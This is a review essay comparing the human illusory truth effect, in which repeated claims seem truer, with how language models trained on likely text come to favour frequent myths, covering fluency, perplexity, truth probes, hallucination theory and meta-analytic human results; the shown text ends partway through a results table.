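# Fluency mistaken for truth in humans and in trained language models

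## What fluency, familiarity and knowledge mean in people and in language models

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to judge a statement truer because they have met it before, even without new evidence for it. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies and found a small but robust effect. For example, the claim that "we only use 10% of our brain" is false, and *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) lists it among the misconceptions that remain widespread despite clear evidence against them. Someone who hears it has probably heard it before, perhaps from a teacher or in a film, which makes it easier to take in. The listener may treat that ease as a reason to believe the claim, although it is not evidence about how brains work.

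Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict likely text. The text they use almost certainly includes the 10% claim many times over, along with plenty of pages that debunk it. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) starts from this mixture and asks which side of it will come out in a model's answers. The title gives the result for popular psychology. For autism the comparison went the other way: *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) put 28 items to people and to three chatbots, and the people erred on 36.2% of them against 44.8% for the chatbots. (One of the three was GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, and about a fifth of the human participants were close to someone with autism, which may have helped them.)

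Error rates like these don't show why a chatbot makes a mistake. It may repeat a myth because the myth was common in its training text, or because it never learned the correct fact. This raises two questions: whether language models mistake familiarity for truth in a way comparable to people, and whether researchers can separate the traces that exposure leaves in a model from the model's knowledge of facts. Both questions depend on words that people use loosely in everyday speech.

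### Ease and memory in people

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person reads, hears, retrieves or understands something. A printed recipe is more fluent than the same recipe in faded handwriting. The review *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz et al., 2021) lists many sources of ease. Some affect how easily a person sees or hears something, such as the contrast between print and background, the clarity of a recording or a speaker's accent. Others affect how easily a person grasps the meaning, such as whether a message is coherent and whether its words often occur together. The reader's state also matters, since too little sleep makes everything harder to follow.

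These sources produce much the same feeling, and people notice the feeling more readily than its source. When they do identify the source, its influence can disappear. Schwarz et al. cite work in which a hard-to-read font stopped affecting people's judgements and choices once they realised that the font was causing the difficulty.

Familiarity is the sense of having met something before, without remembering when or where. *Parallel effects of processing fluency and positive affect on familiarity-based recognition decisions* (Duke, Fiacconi and Köhler, 2014) retells the psychologist George Mandler's classic example, in which a passenger sees the town butcher on a bus and is sure of having seen his face before but cannot place it. Recollection is the retrieval of details of an earlier encounter, such as its time, place or source. The passenger would be recollecting if they remembered buying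 sausages at the butcher's shop last Saturday.

Many psychologists treat familiarity as a signal that varies in strength. *A Roadmap for Understanding Memory* does too, and it describes recollection as a process in which a cue brings back specific details that were present at the time but are absent now. Researchers disagree about whether these are two separate processes. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* (Huang and Shanks, 2021) sets out the rival view that both experiences reflect a single scale of memory strength, and that people report "remembering" when the strength passes a higher threshold. The passenger's two experiences differ on either view.

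Repetition raises both fluency and familiarity, so the two are easy to confuse. But fluency can occur without familiarity. A clear font makes a new sentence easy to read, and a rhyme can make a new proverb easy to take in. An experiment by Jacoby and Whitehouse, which Duke and colleagues describe, shows how people can mistake fluency for familiarity. People studied a list of words and later had to say which test words were old. Just before each test word, the experimenters flashed either the same word or a different one. When the flash lasted 50 milliseconds and people were unaware of it, a matching flash made them more likely to call the test word old, even when it had never been on the list. The effect did not appear when the flash lasted 200 milliseconds. The usual explanation is that people attribute the ease to a past encounter when they have no better account of it.

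The reverse confusion also occurs. Schwarz et al. report that earlier exposure to an item can make people think it was clearer than it was, or stayed on the screen longer than it did. So fluency can produce a feeling of familiarity and can itself result from memory.

The effect of ease without memory on judgements of truth is less certain than older accounts suggest. An early study by Reber and Schwarz found that people more often accepted a statement as true when its colour stood out well from the background. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* reports two online experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* describes the effect of repetition as very robust, and the results from other ways of making a statement easier as mixed. One possible explanation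 is that repetition does more than make a statement easier to read, and that its additional effect involves memory.

Source monitoring means judging where a remembered piece of information came from. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the example of a person trying to decide whether a story about an alien invasion came from a tabloid or a news magazine. Memories do not include a record of their source. According to the theory that *Monitoring what is real* describes, people infer the source from whatever features of the memory survive. For example, people who recall the sound of a news item but no pictures may conclude that they heard it on the radio. Source monitoring matters for belief because the source is often the best reason to discount a claim, and a person who remembers the alien story but forgets that it came from a tabloid no longer has that reason.

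The mere exposure effect is a general rise in favourable ratings after exposure, as when people come to like a face they have seen several times. Because the effect is not specific to truth, an experiment that collects only truth ratings cannot show whether repetition made a statement seem truer or just made it seem better in general.

Knowledge is a stored fact, such as that the Pacific is larger than the Atlantic. Having a fact in memory does not guarantee using it. Schwarz et al. note that repeating the claim "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" makes even people who know that the Pacific is larger more likely to accept it.

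### Prediction, likelihood and hidden states in models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During training, a program runs a passage through the model and compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

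The training procedure does not check whether a passage is true. A page that promotes the 10% myth changes the weights by the same rule as a page that refutes it, and the refutation usually has to state the myth first. The weights still come to store facts, because a network that has stored which ocean is largest can better predict text about oceans. Researchers call information stored in the weights parametric knowledge, to distinguish it from text supplied in the prompt.

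Developers then train the network further, often with human ratings of its answers or with problems whose solutions a program can check. The resulting chatbot is no longer a pure predictor of internet text, so its answer to "Are bats blind?" need not follow from how probable the sentence "Bats are blind" is.

That probability is still worth measuring. The log-likelihood of a text is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to it, and it equals the sum of the logarithms for the separate tokens, each computed in the light of the tokens before it. Since every extra token lowers the sum, long texts score worse than short ones. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

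perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

A lower value means that the text was more expected. Suppose a model splits "Bats are blind." into four tokens, counting the full stop, and gives them these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Bats | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| are | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| blind | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| . | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The logarithms add up to about −7.6, which is the log-likelihood. Dividing by four gives −1.9, and exp(1.9) is about 6.7. A model that spread its probability evenly over 6.7 tokens at every step would get the same score.

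If "sighted" replaces "blind" with a probability of 0.001 and the other three probabilities stay the same, the log-likelihood falls to about −13.1 and the perplexity rises to about 27. Bats can see, so the model gives the true sentence a lower probability than the false one. These numbers are made up, but this could happen in a real model because perplexity measures how well a text fits the patterns of the training data, and a popular falsehood in stock wording can fit them very well.

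Perplexity is the nearest thing a model has to processing fluency. Schwarz et al. report that people are more likely to believe claims whose phrases often occur together in the language at large, even when the claim as a whole is new to them. A model's likelihoods reflect the same sort of regularity. But an awkward sentence takes a human reader more time and effort, whereas a standard language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for expected and unexpected tokens and assigns them different probabilities.

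Low perplexity does not prove that a model was trained on a given claim, because good grammar and common words also lower perplexity, much as clear print can make a sentence easy to read the first time someone sees it. A useful broader term is "familiarity signal", meaning any quantity in a model that rises with its exposure to a wording, a name or a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Log-likelihood is one such signal, though it also rises with good grammar and common words.

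Other signals may lie inside the network. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents each token by a list of numbers, often thousands long, called the hidden state. The hidden state at the word "blind" depends on the words before it and can carry information about grammar, topic and what is likely to follow. Researchers can record these lists and train a small classifier, called a probe, to test whether true and false statements produce different patterns in them.

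Applied to a language model, "belief" means a pattern of answers and hidden states. A model believes that bats are blind if it affirms the claim under many different wordings, builds on it when answering related questions, and has hidden states that fit those answers. Using the word this way does not imply anything about whether the model has experiences. Psychologists define fluency partly as a feeling, so a comparison between people and models can cover how the fluency signal affects judgement but has to leave out the feeling.

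### Exposure in the prompt and exposure in training

For a language model, a "familiar" claim can mean one that appeared earlier in the prompt (the text the model is currently processing) or one that was frequent in the training data.

Exposure to a claim in the prompt does not change a model's weights, so it has no effect on a new conversation that doesn't include that text. Within the same conversation, the model can use the exact words of the claim, and any source given for it, when computing the next token. If "Bats are blind" appears at the top of a prompt, the same words usually become much more probable further down, because models learn in training that texts repeat themselves.

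Exposure in training changes the weights, but they hold no index of which page contributed what, and the original pages are no longer available to the model when someone asks a question. This is closer to long-term memory in people, who can remember a claim after losing any record of its source. In the human studies that Schwarz et al. review, participants judge statements minutes to months after reading them and cannot consult the earlier list, whereas a model with the list still in its prompt can.

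The two kinds of exposure need different experiments. To study exposure in the prompt, a researcher can include a statement earlier in some of a trained model's prompts but not in others, then compare the model's ratings. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) used this type of design. It also varied the attribute the model rated, because repetition might raise ratings of every kind, which the paper calls an "illusory rating effect". *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) studies repetition in simulated social media. Its title refers to the same concern, in the form of the mere exposure effect.

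Training is harder to study because the researcher has to control, or at least count, what is in the training data. One method is to train copies of a model on data that differ only in how often a claim appears. A cheaper method is to count how often names and claims occur in an existing training set and compare the counts with the model's errors. But commercial developers seldom publish their data, so researchers often have to use proxies such as a topic's popularity.

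*CogBias* (2026), a project on measuring human-like biases in language models, cites earlier work in likening the illusory truth effect to "knowledge illusions", in which a model assigns high confidence to false information that appeared often in its training data. This claim is about how training shapes a model's weights, so repeating a sentence in a prompt cannot settle it. A model could rate a statement no higher after ten repetitions in the prompt and still, because of its training data, state as fact the myth that people use only 10% of their brains.

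## Why familiarity can indicate truth, and when it misleads

Psychologists agree that repetition makes a claim seem truer, but they disagree about why. Their explanations make different predictions about new claims, claims that contradict familiar ones, and people who have learned to distrust sentences that are easy to process.

### Explanations of the human effect

According to the fluency account, reading a statement once makes it easier to process the next time. The reader notices the ease but not its cause, and takes it as a sign that the statement is true. If so, anything else that makes a statement easier to process should have the same effect. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested this prediction in an early study, *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999). The 229 undergraduates in the study accepted statements such as "City A is in Country B" more often when they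 were shown in blue or red than in fainter colours.

Hansen and colleagues later reported that ease of reading affects truth judgments most when it is unexpected, for instance when a clear statement follows several fainter ones. In the two online experiments in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) found no effect of either colour contrast or surprise. When they pooled their data with the published studies, the evidence for an effect of colour contrast looked weaker than before.

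Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, trace the more reliable effect of repetition to memory. The words of a statement call up "references", the concepts and associations that a person already has for them. People judge a statement true when it has many references and these fit together. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, give the example "The Pan-American Highway is the longest road in the world". A reader may already connect the highway with "road" but not with "longest". Reading the sentence creates that link, which is already there at the next reading. Prior knowledge can also make a statement seem true without any repetition. *The illusory certainty* uses the sentence "The California Condor is the world's largest bird of prey", which sounds plausible to anyone who knows that condors are large, while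 the same sentence about a sparrow hawk does not.

Ease still has a role in this theory, but it results from coherent links. The theory also predicts that a new statement should seem truer if it shares references with statements the person has already read, and Unkelbach and Rom's fourth experiment found this. Ye and colleagues cite work by Udry and Barber in which the effect appeared only when the repeated statements conveyed the same meaning, so reusing the words is not enough.

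The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people initially believe any idea they consider, and that rejecting it takes a further step. If so, someone who reads a false claim in a quiz may believe it and never take the step of rejecting it. The illusory truth effect would then be a change of belief that doesn't require a feeling of ease.

In *Illusory implications*, Mikell and Powell (2025) looked for a way to distinguish a change in belief from the effects of fluency. Suppose a person reads "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986" and later rates the truth of "The space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003". The sentences share almost no words. If the person now believes the first, the second should seem less true, and fluency would not explain that drop. Across three preregistered experiments with 1,020 participants, they found that reading such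 premises shifted ratings of the statements they implied or ruled out.

Direct contradictions give a similar result. In one of Unkelbach and Rom's experiments, people rated contradictions of statements they had seen as less true than entirely new statements, even though they responded to the contradictions faster. This is hard to explain by ease alone. But it doesn't decide between Gilbert's account and referential theory, which also predicts the result because a contradiction fits badly with the links that the earlier reading created. Participants also weren't warned that some statements were false, so they had an ordinary reason to believe what they read. Mikell and Powell designed their reading tasks to remove that reason.

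Repetition does not reliably make people believe very implausible claims, such as "The Earth is a perfect square". Referential theory can explain this, but so can Gilbert's account, if people reject such a claim as soon as they read it.

### Learning what ease means

Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, argued that people learn from experience to associate ease with truth rather than falsehood. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, describe the test. Participants first saw statements they knew to be true or false, such as "A day has 24 h." and "Aluminum is heavier than gold." For one group, all the true statements were easy to read and all the false ones were hard to read. For the other group, this was reversed. Both groups then judged obscure claims, including one about how cactuses reproduce. The first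 group showed the usual effect, judging easy-to-read claims true more often than hard-to-read ones, while the second group judged them true less often.

The reversal even appeared when the training used colour and the test used repetition, as if people treated both as the same kind of ease. But when Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) varied colour and repetition independently, a reversal learned with colour did not carry over to repetition. They also found it harder to teach people that repeated statements were false than that statements in easy-to-read colours were. The link between repetition and truth may be hard to undo in one session after a lifetime of hearing true things more than once, or repetition may work partly through memory, as referential theory holds.

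In *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, Unkelbach and Stahl find that repetition automatically makes claims easier to process, but that what people conclude from this ease can change. Taking ease as a sign of truth is sensible only if familiar claims really are more often true.

### When familiarity is evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a familiar claim is true:

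P(true | familiar) = P(familiar | true) × P(true) ÷ P(familiar)

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 claims are true, and that a person has met half of the true claims and 30% of the false ones before. About 80% of the familiar claims are then true, compared with 70% of all the claims, so familiarity indicates truth. If the person had instead met 60% of the false claims, only about 66% of the familiar claims would be true, and familiarity would be misleading.

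| | Familiar: true / false | Share true | Unfamiliar: true / false | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims familiar at rate 0.3 | 350 / 90 | 0.80 | 350 / 210 | 0.63 |
| False claims familiar at rate 0.6 | 350 / 180 | 0.66 | 350 / 120 | 0.74 |

In the first setting, familiarity raises the probability that a claim is true from 0.70 to about 0.80, so a person who relies on it is reasoning well. In the second setting, familiarity lowers the probability to 0.66. Most familiar claims are still true there, so experience would seem to confirm that they can be trusted, even though a familiar claim is less likely to be true than an unfamiliar one. Whether familiarity counts for or against a claim depends on whether true claims are familiar more often than false ones, not on the overall share of true claims.

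Reber and Unkelbach defend reliance on fluency with a different calculation. They consider only statements that a person has already met, and assume that exposure makes true and false ones equally fluent. The probability that a fluent statement is true then equals the share of true statements among those the person has met. If that share is above one half, they argue, the person is justified in using fluency. In their example, 90% of the statements are true and the person accepts 60% of them at random, which makes 58% of judgements correct (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58). That is better than guessing, but a person who accepted every statement would be right 90% of the time. The success comes from the high share of true statements, because fluency does not help the person tell true statements from false ones here.

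A reviewer of their paper showed that the probability of a fluent statement being true depends heavily on which statements one counts. Suppose that one in 1,000 of all possible statements is true, and that a third of the true statements and a thousandth of the false ones feel fluent to a person. A fluent statement then has a probability of about 0.25 of being true, which is 250 times the probability for all statements but still means that it is probably false.

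There are reasons to expect true claims to be repeated more often than false ones. Reber and Unkelbach note that the Pyramid of Cheops has only one present height but any number of wrong ones, so people who state it correctly all give the same figure, while those who get it wrong tend to give different ones. Speakers also mostly try to say what they believe. But Reber and Unkelbach had no direct evidence on how many of the statements people encounter are true, and the argument from differing errors fails when many people repeat the same error, such as the myth that we use only 10% of our brains.

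*Truth feels easy* reports five experiments in which 712 participants found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false. The difference disappeared when they did not know whether a statement was true. Ease therefore seems to depend on what a person already believes, so a long-held false belief could feel as easy as a true one.

What people hear also depends on what others choose to pass on. Reber and Unkelbach cite a study in which stomach cancer caused about five times as many deaths as homicide, although people came across reports of homicide far more often. On social media, the rates may resemble the second row of the table. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* (Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach, 2020) cites an analysis of Twitter in which false news spread faster and to more people than true news.

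### What training on likely text does with truth

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, minimises the average of −log p(x) over the training texts, where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to text x. The formula has no term for whether x is true. Suppose that 60% of the passages that raise a certain question answer it with a myth and 40% with the fact. If the model gives the myth probability q, its average loss at that point is

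−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.6. Swapping "myth" and "fact" changes nothing in the calculation. Where the surrounding text offers no further clue, the best prediction simply matches the frequencies.

Usually, though, the surrounding text offers clues, and whether that text is true can be one of them. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A network that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second, so training would favour a signal for truth even though the loss doesn't measure truth directly.

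Some indirect evidence that false statements cluster comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, both events in a pair from one article would have that label about 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. The evidence is indirect because the labels record only whether an article presents an event as having happened.

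The main experiment used artificial data. Each example consisted of a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, along the lines of "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Either both attributes were correct or both were random. A network that works out from the first pair which sort of example it is processing can predict the last attribute better. If a share ρ of the examples is true and there are very many possible attributes, the saving in bits is

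H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This saving is one bit when half the examples are true, and only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even the smaller saving was enough for a one-layer network to learn to encode whether an example was true. With 99% true examples, the network memorised the correct attributes of 512 subjects within about 1,000 batches of training, but it still predicted the correct attribute with near certainty after a false first pair. After about 7,500 batches, a linear classifier could suddenly tell true from false examples by the network's hidden states. At around the same time, the network's predictions became less confident after a false first pair.

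The signal comes from comparing the attribute in the text with the one the network has memorised. When the two match, their contributions to the hidden state partly cancel, leaving a shorter vector. A normalisation step then rescales every vector to the same length. This magnifies what remains in the shorter vectors, including the prediction of the next attribute, so that prediction is more confident after a true pair.

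Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, fits the proposal in that it gave the correct answer about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues do not assume that large models use exactly the same mechanism. More importantly, "true" in their artificial data means the attribute that most often follows a subject. If most training text described bats as blind, a network of this kind could classify the myth as true and its correction as false. Training on likely text can therefore produce a signal that is separate from the probability of a particular sentence, but that signal may still depend on which claims are most common in the training text.

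### Errors from rare facts and errors from common myths

Pretraining would lead to errors even if every training text were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this by relating the production of answers to an easier task, deciding whether a given answer is valid. They imagine a test made up half of valid answers and half of random errors, and they use the model as the judge: an answer counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The rate at which the model produces errors then has a lower limit:

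production errors ≥ 2 × (judging errors) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio of valid to wrong answers is tiny. The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to answers above the threshold and the share of such answers in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because while a gap remains, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss. If, hypothetically, the model misjudges 10% of the answers in the birthday test and δ is zero, it must produce wrong answers at least 19% of the time.

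Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. The error rate on these facts depends on what share of them appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, we should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A finished chatbot can avoid such errors by answering "I don't know" more often than that answer appears in its training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. If tests deducted nine points for a wrong answer, a model could expect to gain from guessing only when it was more than 90% sure.

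This theorem concerns facts that appear too rarely in a model's training data, whereas popular myths appear there very often. Kalai and colleagues discuss myths under the heading "garbage in, garbage out" and offer no theorem about them. They also cite evidence that training after pretraining reduces common misconceptions.

For errors that come from too much exposure, one partial remedy is to correct an answer's score for how common the answer is in general:

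score = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer)

The first term is the log-probability of the answer given the question, and the second is its log-probability without the question. The score is high when the question makes the answer much more likely.

| Question | Answer | Probability without the question | Probability after the question | Score (natural logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 8.5 |
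| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | 0.00001 | 0.30 | 10.3 |
| How much of their brains do people use? | 10% | 0.001 | 0.60 | 6.4 |
| How much of their brains do people use? | Nearly all | 0.0005 | 0.15 | 5.7 |

When a language model is asked for the capital of Australia, Sydney has a higher probability than Canberra, partly because people write about Sydney so much. Subtracting each name's general frequency puts Canberra ahead. When the question is how much of the brain people use, the same subtraction leaves the myth, "10%", ahead of "nearly all", because many texts link that answer to that question. The score measures the strength of this link, which can be strong because people have repeated a falsehood, so controlling for the popularity of names and phrases does not control for the popularity of claims. The correction can also go too far and favour an answer merely because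 it is rare.

### Four tests of a comparable error

Several writers have used psychological terms to describe models' mistakes. In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) suggested "source amnesia" for a case in which Llama 2 7B described detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter, and then cited a paper that does not exist. They used "availability heuristics" for a model's tendency to draw on what appeared often in its training data. The names fit the outputs, but different processes can produce similar outputs. To show that a model makes the same kind of error as people, evidence would have to pass four tests.

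1. Exposure raises the model's truth verdicts without adding evidence. As Mikell and Powell point out, being told something is normally a reason to believe it, whereas reading it in a true-or-false quiz is not. A model that accepts a claim because several encyclopedias state it has learned from testimony, and may be right to do so. The exposure should therefore come in text that gives no reason for belief, and the comparison should be with similar claims that the model has not met. In people, Ye and colleagues put the average effect at 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects.

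2. The rise is specific to truth. Repetition might strengthen any judgement, or make a model more inclined to answer "yes". Corneille and colleagues tested this in people by changing the question. When they asked 49 participants whether statements had served as fake news on social media, the participants said yes to 52% of the repeated statements and 42% of the new ones. When a later experiment asked simply whether statements were false, repetition made people less likely to say so. Repetition therefore did not raise every judgement, and its effect depended on what people took familiarity to mean in that setting. A study of models should likewise ask about truth, about falsehood, and about something irrelevant such as how interesting a claim is.

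3. The rise occurs although the model has contrary knowledge available. Otherwise the model may simply not know the fact, like a model that has to guess an obscure birthday. Researchers can check by asking for the fact in several wordings before the exposure. Among people, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, found that one earlier reading made climate-sceptical claims seem truer to participants who accepted climate science, although they still rated claims in line with the science higher. Lisa Fazio and colleagues have modelled how this could happen, for instance if people sometimes rely on fluency without consulting what they know.

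4. Information about the source fails to prevent the rise. Begg and colleagues told participants that statements in a male voice were true and those in a female voice false, or the reverse. As Reber and Unkelbach report, people later judged the statements from the "false" voice true more often than new ones. Other results are less striking: Riesthuis and Woods cite an experiment from the same work in which an untrustworthy voice did prevent the effect, and Ye and colleagues note that plain "false" labels have eliminated it. According to the source-monitoring framework, a label can only help someone who still connects it with the claim. In a model, researchers should therefore check whether it can name the source when asked. A model that names an unreliable source correctly and still rates the claim as truer has a different problem from one that kept the claim and lost the label.

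## Experiments on repetition and belief in people

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first reported the illusory truth effect in 1977. In three sessions, each two weeks apart, they gave college students 60 plausible statements and asked them to rate how sure they were that each one was true. Some statements appeared in every session, and the rest were new each time. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, give two examples from the experiment: "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", which is true, and "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", which is false because capybaras are rodents. Ratings of the repeated statements rose from one session to the next, about as much for false statements as for true ones.

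Most later experiments use a shorter version of this design. Participants first read a list of statements and do a simple task with each one, such as rating how interesting it is or sorting it by topic. Minutes, days or weeks later, they rate the truth of a list that mixes those statements with new ones. Each statement is old for some participants and new for others, so differences between the statements themselves can't explain a difference in ratings between old and new. Researchers also look for statements that few people know to be true or false. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) tested 240 trivia statements on a separate group and kept the 128 with average ratings closest to the middle of the scale, so that ratings could move in either direction.

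### How large the effect is

Ye and colleagues drew 366 comparisons of repeated and new statements from their 182 studies, with 31,184 participants in total. Almost all of this research comes from Europe and North America. They left out studies in which people read a statement more than once before the test, so their average describes what a single earlier encounter does. Because the studies used different rating scales, they converted each result into a standard measure called Hedges' g:

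g = c × (mean rating of repeated statements − mean rating of new statements) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary, and c is a number slightly below one that corrects a bias in small samples. The estimate was g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. In Hassan and Barber's experiments, participants' average ratings of new statements, on a scale from 1 to 6, had a standard deviation of about 0.66, so an effect of 0.37 would raise the average rating by about a quarter of a point. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person's average for repeated statements would be higher than another random person's average for new ones about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

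The figure is corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. This tendency can arise when small studies with weak results go unpublished, and an earlier review had found that 96% of studies of the effect reported significant results. Ye and colleagues related each effect to the square of its standard error, a measure of imprecision, and estimated what a study with a standard error of zero would find. This method is less accurate when true effects differ a lot between studies, as they do here. Many studies also left out numbers needed for the calculation, and the corrected estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on what Ye and colleagues assumed about them.

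The size of the effect varies widely between experiments. The variances that Ye and colleagues report imply that true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, repetition would make statements seem *less* true in about a fifth of the comparisons. Some of the spread comes from experiments that marked some statements as false, and some may arise because effects are divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, which differs between studies. The design features that Ye and colleagues recorded account for about 37% of the variance between studies.

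### First encounters, cues and warnings

The features that mattered most concern what happens when people first meet a statement.

| What happened at first exposure | g | 95% interval | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| Participants did an irrelevant task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
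| Participants just read or listened | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| A cue indicated that the statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
| No cue | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| A cue indicated that the statement was true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |

These averages don't adjust for other differences between the studies. When Ye and colleagues held the other recorded features constant, judging truth at first exposure still reduced the effect by 0.32 compared with an irrelevant task. A cue that a statement was false reduced it by 0.66 compared with no cue.

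Someone who has to decide whether capybaras are marsupials may recall what they know about capybaras, which may help when they see the statement again. They may also remember their first answer and repeat it. But this protection seems to be brief. Ye and colleagues cite research in which it disappeared after about two days. Hasher and colleagues held their sessions two weeks apart, which may be why they found an effect even though their students judged truth in every session.

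To signal that a statement was false, some experimenters labelled it as disputed, added a phrase such as "it is unlikely that", or attributed it to an unreliable speaker. Others told participants the right answer after they had read the statement. On average, people who had seen one of these cues later rated the statement as less true than new statements, so they must have remembered something of the correction.

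It is much harder to say which kind of cue works best. Feedback at the end of the exposure phase reduced the effect most, by 1.12, but this estimate rests on only seven effect sizes. Immediate feedback reduced it by 0.91, based on just two effect sizes. For unreliable sources the reduction was 0.73, based on 16. Labels had no reliable influence, but with only five effect sizes the interval is wide (−0.29 to 0.38). A plain "false" label reduced the effect more than "disputed by a third-party fact-checker", which did little.

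A general warning tells participants that some statements are false without saying which. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference in effect size between studies that gave such a warning before the first exposure (0.34) and studies that didn't (0.44). Warnings just before the test made no difference either (0.38 with a warning and 0.37 without). This is weak evidence that warnings are useless, because Ye and colleagues could not tell whether a warning preceded the first exposure for 162 of the 366 effect sizes, and they counted cues about particular statements as warnings. They also cite an experiment by Jalbert and colleagues in which a warning before the first exposure reduced the effect.

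Repetition had a smaller effect on belief in news headlines (0.17) than in ordinary statements (0.41), perhaps because people read social media posts more warily, or because researchers hadn't chosen headlines whose truth was uncertain. The proportion of true statements in an experiment made no detectable difference. If people adjusted how much they trust familiarity to suit their surroundings, the effect should weaken when most statements are false. But participants who never learn the answers have little chance of noticing how many are false.

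### More repetitions and longer delays

People may encounter the same advertising slogan or political claim dozens of times. To study such repetition, Hassan and Barber showed people obscure but true trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and repeated some statements far more often than others. Each statement stayed on the screen for four seconds, and participants then rated how interesting they found it. In the second experiment, they made 440 ratings in about an hour. A week later, participants rated the truth of the old statements and an equal number of new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

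| Earlier readings | Experiment 1 (51 people) | Experiment 2 (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first reading raised the average rating by 0.62 points, and the next 26 readings together raised it by another 0.61. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, and a logarithm does fit the ratings better than a straight line, but the ratings level off even faster than a logarithm does. A logarithmic curve that rose by 0.62 with the first reading would rise by about another 2.4 points by the 27th, which would exceed the top of the scale. Differences between 9, 18 and 27 readings were not statistically significant. So most of the effect comes from the first few readings, and these experiments don't show whether ratings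 keep rising slowly after that.

Repetition can also backfire when people see a motive behind it. Hassan and Barber cite a study by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview where the founder of a microcredit scheme said up to seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. Readers who saw more repetitions trusted him less and were more likely to think he was trying to persuade them, which worked against their belief in the claim.

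Theories disagree about how the effect of repetition changes with the time between the first reading and the test. It should shrink if it depends on ease or a sense of familiarity, because these fade, but grow if people believe a claim because they have forgotten that it came from a dubious list. Henderson and colleagues tested this on 567 people in Britain, who first sorted 64 statements into topics such as geography or sport. They then took a truth test immediately and again after a day, a week and a month. Each test mixed 16 of the original statements with 16 new ones, and no statement appeared in two tests.

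| Delay | Repeated (scale 1 to 7) | New | Difference | People who rated repeated statements higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
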